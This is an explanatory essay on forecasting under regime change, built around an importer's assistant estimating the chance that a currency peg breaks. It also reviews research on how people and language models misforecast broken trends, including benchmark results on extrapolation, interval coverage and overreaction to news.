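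The rule assumes that before any data arrive, every yearly risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It also assumes that the true risk is the same every year, meaning that the regime lasts, but the importer's assistant now doubts this.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The peg's record gives a 25% chance of a break in the next decade if it is counted as two quiet decades, but 32% if it is counted as 20 quiet years. They propose a formula that gives the same result in any unit of time. After $T$ years without a break, the chance of getting through another $t$ years is $1/(1+t/T)$. For the peg, that means a 4.8% chance of a break next year and 33% over the next decade. They warn that the formula overstates the risk when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

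The forecaster's prior beliefs matter even more. In 1932 the scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave a 50% prior probability to a pattern having no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that, with this prior, the chance that the next trial is an exception after $n$ clean trials is $1/(n+2)^2$. For the peg that is 1/484, or 0.2%, compared with 4.5% under Laplace's rule for the same record.

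Haldane's calculation has the same form as the two-regime formula. After 20 years without a break, the chance that the peg is breakable at all has fallen from 50% to 1/22, and a breakable peg has a 1/22 chance of breaking next year. A 50% prior that the peg is unbreakable is far too high, because a government can always abandon a currency peg. But even a 5% prior cuts the estimated chance of a break next year from 4.5% to 2.2%.

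The example below uses 2% for $p_{\text{old}}$. Laplace's 4.5% would be too high because it covers every way the peg could break, including the regime change that $q$ accounts for separately.

### The peg calculation

Suppose about 5% of long-lived pegs are in serious trouble at any given time, so $q$ starts at 5%. The assistant then learns that this central bank's monthly loss of reserves has doubled. Suppose 60% of troubled pegs show such a jump, but so do 10% of sound ones, because a large debt repayment or a bad harvest can also drain reserves. The jump is then six times as likely if the peg is in trouble as it is if the peg is sound.

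Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by that ratio. The odds of a regime change were 5 to 95. They become 30 to 95, so $q = 30/125 = 24\%$. With $p_{\text{new}}$ at 40%:

$$P(\text{break}) = 0.76 \times 0.02 + 0.24 \times 0.40 = 0.015 + 0.096 \approx 11\%$$

The old regime is still about three times as likely as the new one, but the new one accounts for 86% of the risk. An assistant that forecast only from the more likely regime would answer 2%.

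The same arithmetic applies to an alarm from a statistical test. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 4 has about a 3.5% chance of giving a false alarm within a year on a monthly series. An alarm is therefore at most 28 times as likely if something has changed as if nothing has. At that limit, it would raise a prior of 1% to 22%, and a prior of 5% to 60%. The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If the reserves had been steady, $q$ would have fallen from 5% to 2.3%.

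A language model with a search tool can easily count one piece of evidence several times, for example when it reads five news articles about the same central bank release. If the assistant multiplies the odds by six again after reading a second article, $q$ rises to 65% and the answer to 27%.

Even without such mistakes, $q$ is a rough estimate. If it could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the chance of a break ranges from about 6% to 17%.

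### Estimating the risk in a regime with no history

The other weak input is $p_{\text{new}}$, since this peg has never been through a reserve crisis. The natural analogy is to other pegs that have. Suppose the assistant finds ten pegs with similarly draining reserves, of which four broke within a year. Laplace's rule gives 5/12, or 42%, which could be the source of the 40%. But ten cases are very few, and under the rule's own assumptions the true risk has a 90% chance of lying between 20% and 65%. With $q$ at 24%, varying $p_{\text{new}}$ across that range moves the final answer from 6% to 17%, as much as the doubt about $q$ did.

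The assistant can check the analogy by considering what would let the peg survive. The remaining 44 billion dollars of reserves will last the year only if the outflow falls from 5.5 billion a month to below 3.7 billion, or if new money arrives. Suppose there is a 40% chance that higher interest rates slow the outflow enough and, if they don't, a one-in-three chance of a rescue loan or controls on buying dollars. The peg then survives with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.6$, which again puts $p_{\text{new}}$ at 40%. This agreement would mean little if the assistant had chosen the 40% and the one-in-three with the analogy's answer in mind. It should estimate them independently of the analogy and investigate any large gap between the two results.

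If neither method works, the formula still gives bounds. The chance of a break in the new regime must be between 0 and 1, so with $q$ at 24% the overall chance must be between 1.5% and 25.5%. Since running out of reserves can't make a peg safer, the lower bound rises to 2%. Someone who accepts the 24% but says "anything could happen if the regime has changed" must still put the chance of a break at no more than about one in four.

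### Longer horizons

So far $q$ has covered only changes that have already happened. The regime can also change between the forecast and the outcome. If the chance of that is $h$ each year, the chance of at least one change in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - h)^T$$

With $h$ at 3%, the chance of a change is 3% over one year and $1 - 0.97^{10} = 26\%$ over ten. Allowing for a change adds less than a percentage point to the 11% for the importer's 12-month question, but it can be the largest factor in a long forecast.

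The table below shows this for a peg with no warning signs today. It assumes that the yearly risk of a break is 2% under the old regime and 40% under the new one, and that any change of regime happens at the start of a year and lasts.

| Horizon | Chance that the regime changes | Chance of a break, ignoring regime change | Chance of a break, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 2% | 3% |
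| 5 years | 14% | 10% | 19% |
| 10 years | 26% | 18% | 37% |
| 20 years | 46% | 33% | 62% |

An assistant that ignores regime change is off by one percentage point at one year and by 18 at ten.

People tend to raise their estimates too little as the horizon grows. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years compounds to 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave less than the compounded figure for the longer horizons.

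The compounding formula requires a value for $h$, which nobody knows. If $h$ is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is still 3%, and the chance of a change within ten years falls only from 26% to 25%. Over 50 years, however, it falls from 78% to 66%. For very long horizons, an assistant should compute the answer for several values of $h$ and average the results.

### Why intervals come out too narrow

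A forecast of a number, such as next year's inflation, usually comes with an interval. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, and the share of outcomes that actually fall inside is its *coverage*. Forecasters set the width largely from the size of past errors, so it reflects only the surprises that occurred under the old regime.

For errors that follow a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. If a regime change shifts the average outcome by one standard deviation, the same interval will contain only 60% of outcomes. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, it will contain 48%.

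Real data show drops of this size. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, studied how far ahead Airbnb's customers booked in four world regions. The pandemic shifted bookings towards shorter lead times from March 2020. Katz made 28 one-month-ahead forecasts between July 2020 and January 2021 with each of three models, refitting them every month:

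| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no allowance for a break | 53.6% |
| Sudden, complete shift in March 2020 | 66.1% |
| Gradual shift, with its speed estimated from the data | 79.6% |

The second and third models' central forecasts were about equally accurate. The third did better on coverage because it included uncertainty about how much further the shift would go. These results come from one company and one shock, though, with a known date and an obvious direction. In a second dataset, on how long guests stayed, the change partly reversed, and the sudden-shift model came slightly closer to 80% coverage (83.0% against 85.7%).

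Prediction intervals can narrow just when they should be wider. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) describes forecasts of university intake before and after a change in admission rules. Intervals tuned on 2024 data to cover 90% of outcomes covered 89.3% that year but only 74.6% in 2025. Because 2024 had been unusually calm by the measure that set the intervals' width, the average width fell from 65.6 places in 2024 to 51.2 in 2025, while the average error rose from 11.3 places to 18.5.

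Knowing the date of a change is of limited help. Australia's electricity market switched to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021, a date known in advance. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, found that a 90% interval fixed before the switch covered 51.5% of the next 400 days. One remedy is to discard the old errors and recompute the interval from those since the break. After a large simulated break, this brought coverage within 3.5 points of 90%, on average, by the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 points for the best of five methods that didn't use the date. But 50 monthly forecasts take more than four years to collect. Only one of the nine real announced breaks that Li examined was large, so discarding the history at every announcement would often waste good data.

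A less drastic remedy keeps the old errors but gives more weight to those from periods that resemble the present. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, tested this weighting together with other adjustments on 48 economic series. Of the methods compared, the combination stayed closest to its stated coverage, including during the inflation surge of 2021–23. Another method gave narrower intervals but fell short of its stated coverage on 20 of the series.

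The opposite error, making intervals too wide, occurs when the data already contain a break that the model doesn't account for. The model treats the jump as ordinary noise and allows for more like it. In simulated series with a break, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that 80% intervals from classical methods covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. Widening every interval is therefore a poor fix. The assistant has to check whether the break came before, during or after the period used to set the width.

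For the peg, the assistant should list the two outcomes separately, each with its probability, rather than give an interval. If the rate will be 8 with probability 89% and about 12 with probability 11%, "between 8 and 12" makes 10 look likely, when it is one of the least likely outcomes.

### Leaving room for outcomes nobody has listed

The two-regime formula covers only the old regime and one particular new one, but the future may be neither. The government might, for instance, replace the currency with the dollar, or keep the official rate at 8 while refusing to sell dollars to importers. In the second case the peg has technically held, but the importer still can't pay the bill at that rate.

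An assistant can allow for this by adding a third branch called "something else". If that branch gets a probability of 5%, and the chance of a break within it is set at 50% for lack of a better estimate, the overall chance of a break becomes $0.95 \times 0.11 + 0.05 \times 0.50$, or about 13%.

If the assistant has kept its earlier lists of scenarios, it can replace the guess of 5% with an estimate based on how often the outcome was missing from them. If the outcome was missing in 2 of 30 forecasts, Laplace's rule would give 3/32, or about 9%. This estimate is also a base rate, and it will be too low if the lists came from calmer times.

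The branch must never get a probability of exactly zero. The peg calculation shows why, since multiplying odds of zero by six, or by a million, still gives zero. An assistant that starts with $q = 0$ can therefore never learn that the regime has changed. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically true or false. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

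### The dispute over whether such numbers mean anything

Every input to the peg calculation except the reserves is a judgment, and a long tradition in economics holds that some such judgments should not be expressed as numbers at all. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated *risk*, where people can calculate or measure the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. Economists now call the second kind *Knightian uncertainty*. In a 1937 passage reproduced on the business blog Commoncog, John Maynard Keynes gave examples that include the prospect of a European war and the price of copper 20 years ahead. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters, and that there was no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

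John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They argue that probabilities suit stable and repeated situations, and that people facing an unknowable future should first ask what is going on. The objection is strongest for $q$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, which a forecaster can't estimate from the peg's own record.

One reply is that a probability can express a degree of belief instead of a long-run frequency. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that people can report such beliefs about one-off events like Greece leaving the euro. So the importer's assistant can state a probability, but we need evidence to judge whether it is any good.

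Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, looked for that evidence in 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to match the vaguer terms that intelligence analysts use, such as seven verbal categories or three levels of confidence, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. If the finer distinctions had carried no information, rounding would not have reduced accuracy, and it might even have improved it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

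According to Chivers's (2020) UnHerd review of *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King dismiss results of this kind because they cover only well-defined questions. That does limit what the tournaments can prove, and the forecasting researchers concede part of the point. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the organisers chose questions about outcomes that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely, and say they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

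There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. In the study of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better Brier score than non-specialists (0.034 against 0.057). They also beat a forecast based on the true frequencies, which nobody could have known at the time. On border changes, the specialists did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy ones from a calm period.

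The importer's question is well defined and will be settled within a year, so it is close to the kind on which numerical forecasts have proved useful, although 11% is near the bottom of the tested range. A 50-year forecast of the country's monetary system is much closer to what Keynes had in mind. The assistant can still put a number on it, but there is no track record to show that such numbers are reliable.

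#### Probability and the size of the loss

A separate objection comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his work on rare events. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue that the chance of crossing a threshold says little about how bad things get beyond it. The contribution of all outcomes above a threshold $K$ to the average is

$$K \times P(X > K) + \int_K^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$$

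A yes-or-no forecast gives only the first term. Suppose the exchange rate has a 5% chance of ending above 12, so the first term is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. If the probability of exceeding a given rate falls by a factor of eight each time that rate doubles, the second term is 0.3. If it falls by a factor of only about 2.8, the second term is 1.2. With the same 5% chance, outcomes above 12 therefore add 0.9 to the average in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Taleb and colleagues say that for wars and pandemics, the probability falls so slowly that the second term is infinite.

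The point is correct. An importer with a large debt needs to know how far the currency might fall as well as whether the peg will break. But the probability of a break is still useful. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that anyone who takes precautions against some disasters and ignores others is already tacitly judging which are likely.

For example, suppose the importer owes 1 million dollars, which will cost 8 million in local currency if the peg holds and 12 million if the rate goes to 12. A bank offers to fix the rate at 8 for a fee of 320,000 in local currency. This protection saves 4 million if the peg breaks, so it lowers the importer's average cost if the chance of a break exceeds $0.32/4 = 8\%$. If the importer is deciding on average cost alone, declining the offer because the future is unknowable amounts to acting as though the chance were below 8%.

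### When a range serves better than one number

*Imprecise probability*, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in full in 1991, represents belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Using it, the assistant would give the chance of a break in the old pattern as 6% to 17%. On its own, that range settles a decision only if every value in it favours the same action.

The importer's break-even point of 8% lies inside the range. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision-making* for long-term policy, and it suits such cases. The analyst tests each option across many possible futures, looks for one that does acceptably in most of them, and works out when it would fail. At a 6% chance of a break, buying protection costs the importer 80,000 more on average than going without. At 17%, it saves 360,000 on average. At worst, buying protection wastes the 320,000 fee, while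 going without leaves the importer 3.68 million worse off than buying would have. Most people would buy, without needing to settle whether the chance is 6% or 17%. The protection would fail only if the bank that sold it couldn't pay, which is a real danger in a currency crisis and worth checking.

These methods have drawbacks. Choosing the ends of a range takes as much judgment as choosing the middle, and cautious rules can make people spend too much on protection against unlikely dangers. Ranges are also hard to score. "Between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, so a developer who rewarded ranges for being right would teach the model to give uselessly wide ones.

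For a bet on this one break, only the average of the range matters, because the formula is linear in $q$. An assistant that thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely values for $q$ gets the same answer as one that is sure of 25%. The range is useful when the user's decision changes somewhere inside it, as the importer's does at 8%. It also helps when the user knows something about $q$ that the assistant doesn't, such as what a contact at the central bank thinks, and can use it to pick a value.

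Another reason to give a range is that new evidence may soon move the estimate. If next month's reserve figures turn out to be three times as likely under one regime as under the other, the 11% will become about 20% or about 6%, depending on which regime they support. An 11% estimate based on hundreds of similar pegs in a stable regime would hardly move. A user who can wait a month before buying protection needs to know whether the estimate could change that much.

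Someone exposed to many outcomes at once needs to see the forecast under each regime, because a single probability for each outcome, even with a range around it, doesn't show how likely the outcomes are to happen together. Suppose an investor holds the currencies of ten countries with pegs like this one, all under pressure from the same rise in foreign interest rates, and each peg has an 11% chance of breaking. If the breaks were independent, the chance of four or more would be about 2%. But if a single regime change affects either all ten pegs or none, the chance is about 15%, because four or more breaks are likely if the regime has changed.

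In many other cases one number is enough. If the bank charged the importer 80,000 for the same protection, the break-even point would be 2%, and buying it would be worthwhile at every value from 6% to 17%.

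## How people and models err when a trend breaks

A forecaster can know the two-regime formula and still feed it bad estimates. An assistant that trusts the peg's 20-year record too much will put the importer's risk near 2%, when the weighted answer was 11%. One that trusts the latest figures too much will call a break almost certain, because the central bank's monthly losses have risen from 2.5 to 5.5 billion dollars. If they grow by the same factor again, the bank will lose 12.1 billion a month and exhaust its 44 billion in under four months.

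People and models make both errors, and models have made both on the same data.

### Extending growth too far

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the most detailed evidence on this error. It reports that more capable models can give worse forecast distributions than less capable ones when forecasting quantities that grow ever faster and may then collapse. The study compared about 30 models, the newest from early 2026, and measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard benchmarks.

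#### The game worlds

The first test used *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark built on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, do research and fight wars. The computer plays every side. The benchmark stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a report of roughly 300 lines. The report includes a log of events and lists figures for every five turns, such as each civilization's treasury, territory and cities. The forecaster then predicts values at 30-turn steps from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers generate new games for the test, so the outcomes can't be in any model's training data.

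Each forecast consists of the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should fall below a well-judged 90th percentile 90% of the time.

In one game, the Afghani civilization had 215 gold at turn 50 and 279 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would have about 66,000 gold if its treasury kept growing at the same percentage rate, or about 1,600 if it kept adding 6.4 gold a turn. Neither is a safe guess, because in 91% of the simulated worlds treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak.

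Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by accuracy on the CRPS, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation would be +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 if it always forecast worse. It was +0.67 at turn 90 and fell to −0.42 by turn 270. With only 28 models, the 95% confidence interval for the turn-270 correlation is wide, from −0.72 to −0.02, and barely excludes zero.

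The forecasts covered six quantities. Treasury, territory, population and number of cities often fall during a game, and all four had negative correlations at turn 270. The number of technologies and the overall score rarely or never fall for long, and their correlations were positive. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. The correlation for the other three quantities that often fall was −0.26 (p = 0.18).

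#### Pinball loss and the 90th percentile

To find where the damage came from, the team scored each percentile separately with *pinball loss*. If $z$ is the stated percentile, $\tau$ its level (0.9 for the 90th) and $y$ the outcome, the loss is

$$L_\tau(z,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-z) & \text{if } y \ge z \\ (1-\tau)(z-y) & \text{if } y < z \end{cases}$$

The pinball loss for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 if the outcome is above it and raises the loss by 0.1 if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, so the expected loss is lowest at the true 90th percentile. Averaging the pinball loss over all percentiles and doubling the result gives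 the CRPS.

Suppose one model gives 2,000 gold as its 90th percentile for the Afghani treasury at turn 270, and another gives 66,000:

| Treasury at turn 270 | Loss for a 90th percentile of 2,000 | Loss for a 90th percentile of 66,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 170 | 6,570 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 6,300 |

The higher forecast does much worse in both rows, even though the treasury stays below it both times and exceeds the lower forecast in the second row. Each unit of overshoot adds only a small penalty, but a forecast of exponential growth can overshoot by tens of thousands of units.

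For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, but it barely changed at the 10th percentile. The more capable models raised the top of their forecast ranges in line with the growth and left the bottom where it was.

#### Epidemics with a linear control

A strategy game is too complicated to show what triggers the problem, so the team also simulated 50 epidemics. The standard *SIR model* divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered, and sets each day's new infections to $\beta S I/N$, where $\beta$ measures how easily the disease spreads. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow by a roughly constant percentage. At 10% a day, 100 daily cases would become 49 billion after 210 days. The simulated populations had at most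 a million people, and in each epidemic a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%.

The models saw 60 days of unlabeled, rising numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. In a control experiment where the series grew linearly and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61, and it stayed positive when the drop was permanent. So a crash makes more capable models do worse only if the growth before it is faster than linear.

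The team did not test fast growth that continues, where a high 90th percentile would presumably pay off.

#### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The same pattern appeared in real data when the models saw only the numbers:

| Data | Longest forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy | Change in correlation when the prompt named the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons in the US, 1928–62 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | +0.36 |
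| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 48 months | −0.59 | 0.00 |

Measles is the most convincing case because the team used every pre-vaccine season that had enough data and at least a modest peak. The team chose the other three cases because their trends had broken, so those cases can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. On measles, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64), but the advantage was gone by about eight weeks ahead. There was no significant effect for influenza, which rises less steeply.

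The researchers then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Telling the models that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped on house prices but made little difference on COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the subject helped a great deal on COVID-19 and house prices, partly on measles, and not at all on hyperinflation.

The COVID-19 improvement is hard to interpret. The prompt gave the country and the start date, and the models' training data probably covered what happened there, so they may have reproduced the outcome instead of forecasting it. A higher correlation also shows only that the more capable models improved relative to the others, and their forecasts could still be poor.

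Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. The team asked four models what was happening in each of the 12 economies at the time, and they correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In the other two, the models described Indonesia's boom before its currency collapsed in late 1997, which was accurate but incomplete.

Claude Opus 4.6 raised the right possibility when forecasting from Brazilian prices of the late 1980s. It wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", then continued with "But following the trend", and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. In terms of the two-regime formula, it gave the new regime almost no weight.

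#### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. To separate two of them, Merrill and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used both the base version, which has learned only to continue text, and the "instruct" version, which has had further training to follow instructions and behave well. All four models continued the same 100 epidemic series and 100 linear series. At 210 days, their errors on the CRPS were:

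| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the results. Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics but hardly changed the error on the typical one. In the larger model, it did so on 63% of the epidemics and also made the typical forecast worse.

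The experiment can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combines several steps and doesn't release the versions in between. It also doesn't show that other companies' training has the same effect.

#### How a different score reverses the verdict

On the game's yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed its turn-60 level, more capable models forecast better (a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy). Merrill and colleagues also turned the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts by reading off the probability that each quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that can fall, more capable models did better on these forecasts under the Brier score (+0.50), but worse when the CRPS was applied to the same percentile forecasts (−0.51).

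For example, suppose two models both give a 25% chance that the Afghani treasury will exceed 1,000 gold, but one puts its 90th percentile at 2,000 and the other at 66,000. If the treasury ends at 300, both get a Brier score of 0.0625, but their pinball losses at the 90th percentile are 170 and 6,570.

On measles, the Brier score favoured more capable models at every threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Most of the error therefore came from forecasts far above the usual range of outcomes. Much of this error doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether cases will exceed a hospital's capacity, but it does matter to someone ordering enough vaccine to cover the forecast's 90th percentile.

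### Newer models, and forecasts that are too low

Merrill and colleagues ran the epidemic and real-data tests at minimal reasoning effort, but that probably doesn't explain the results. Among 11 models that reasoned normally in the game, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, although that figure is uncertain with so few models (p = 0.07). In a smaller measles test, turning on extended reasoning for three leading models changed the correlation by less than 0.03.

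The age of the models matters more. In November, a second paper called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test of 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times from the same turn to compare a forecast with the whole spread of possible outcomes.

This time, more capable models generally did better. Across nine sets of questions from three simulators, the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.86. On the game's numerical questions, the correlation was positive at every horizon, including turn 210, where it had been −0.36 in the May study.

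The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differed. The November game test stopped at turn 210 and left out questions about treasury values, which had produced the clearest failures in May. The November epidemic questions included the disease's characteristics and covered at most 40 days ahead, whereas the earlier ones gave unlabelled numbers and covered up to 210 days. But the newer result makes "more capable models forecast worse" unsafe as a general rule, since it may hold only for long forecasts of explosive growth, or only for older models.

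For the November epidemics, a plain SIR calculation using only figures from the report beat 17 of the 24 models. An assistant that can run code should do that calculation instead of guessing where the curve will go.

#### Both errors in the same data

A well-judged 75th percentile should be too low 25% of the time. In the November game test, it was too low 55.8% of the time at turn 210. On the same 1,339 measles seasons that Merrill and colleagues used, it was too low 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks. The models had seen only the first 12 weeks of each outbreak, and most underestimated how high it would go.

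The May study's appendix contains the same evidence. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, and more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. The more capable models still had worse average scores, because a few enormous overshoots outweighed many ordinary misses. Five models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for average CRPS but not for calibration.

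For treasuries, the typical error was in the opposite direction. At the two longest horizons, roughly half the outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile, according to the June paper that introduced the benchmark.

The game also shows how an uneventful record can mislead a forecaster. By turn 60, hardly any civilization had captured or destroyed a city, but both became common later. A simple forecast that added the average change in the other games to the current value had an error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the models saw only one game. But the importer's assistant has the same limitation if it looks only at this peg's 20 years and not at what happened to other pegs.

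The models overestimated the chance of rare events. Lee and colleagues asked about events in a city simulator that had an average chance of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Across eight models, the average overestimate was 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question and 7 points when it contained 50. Users normally ask one question at a time, so a 10% forecast for an unlikely event with no warning signs deserves some suspicion.

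### Expecting too little change: forecasts of AI

AI progress has produced the clearest recent example of people trusting an old trend too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

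| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

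In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 60%, a forecast of 40% will be 20 points off whichever trend holds. As with the peg, an assistant should list the two outcomes separately, each with its probability.

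His second mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who has just seen a two-point rise and expects another will predict that 10% becomes 12% instead of 20%.

People erred on AI benchmarks by failing to project continued exponential growth, the reverse of the models' error on the artificial epidemics. No rule about the shape of a curve would have worked in both cases. Knowing what drove the growth would have helped more. An epidemic slows when fewer people are left to infect. Todd argued in March 2025 that the four main drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028. So far they have, and his account of the causes has held up better than the numbers he attached to it.

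"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most of the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. The people in that survey expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later, even though he was more bullish than most of his own panel.

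The misses are also related, because if AI as a whole speeds up, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue will all come out too low. Ten such misses are therefore much weaker evidence of a general human bias than ten misses in unrelated fields. The forecasts also did not all err in the same direction. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right.

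### When news makes the forecast worse

Recent information can correct an outdated base rate, but models often misjudge how much it should change the forecast. In the November game test, Lee and colleagues asked for a probability, revealed one true fact about turns 61 to 90, and asked again. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But their average forecasts moved by 17 percentage points, although the replays showed that the true probabilities had shifted by only 7. Some of that movement corrected bad first answers, but overall the updated forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

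The models did worst when the fact was about the same quantity they had to forecast, such as when they learned that a civilization had lost three cities and then had to forecast how many cities it would have. In these cases, the update made their forecasts clearly less accurate.

Forecasters given real news must also decide what to believe. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from the first half of 2025. The models answered each question with and without news, which consisted of up to ten extracts from before the question's creation date. Averaged over the four models, news raised accuracy from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but lowered it from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology.

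Each field had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, and the pattern across fields could easily change with a new sample. The paper's Brier scores look unreliable too. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50%, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The worked examples are more useful than the averages, and they illustrate three errors.

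*Recency bias* means giving the latest news too much weight compared with the longer record. In one example, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it gave this a 34% chance and correctly answered no. After reading that the index was close to record highs and that analysts had raised their targets, it gave a 54% chance and answered yes.

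Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model first answered no with 85% confidence, reasoning that such policies take time. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it switched to yes with 65% confidence. The headlines described only a possibility, but the question required a policy in force by the deadline. Karkar and Chopra call this error *rumour overweighting*.

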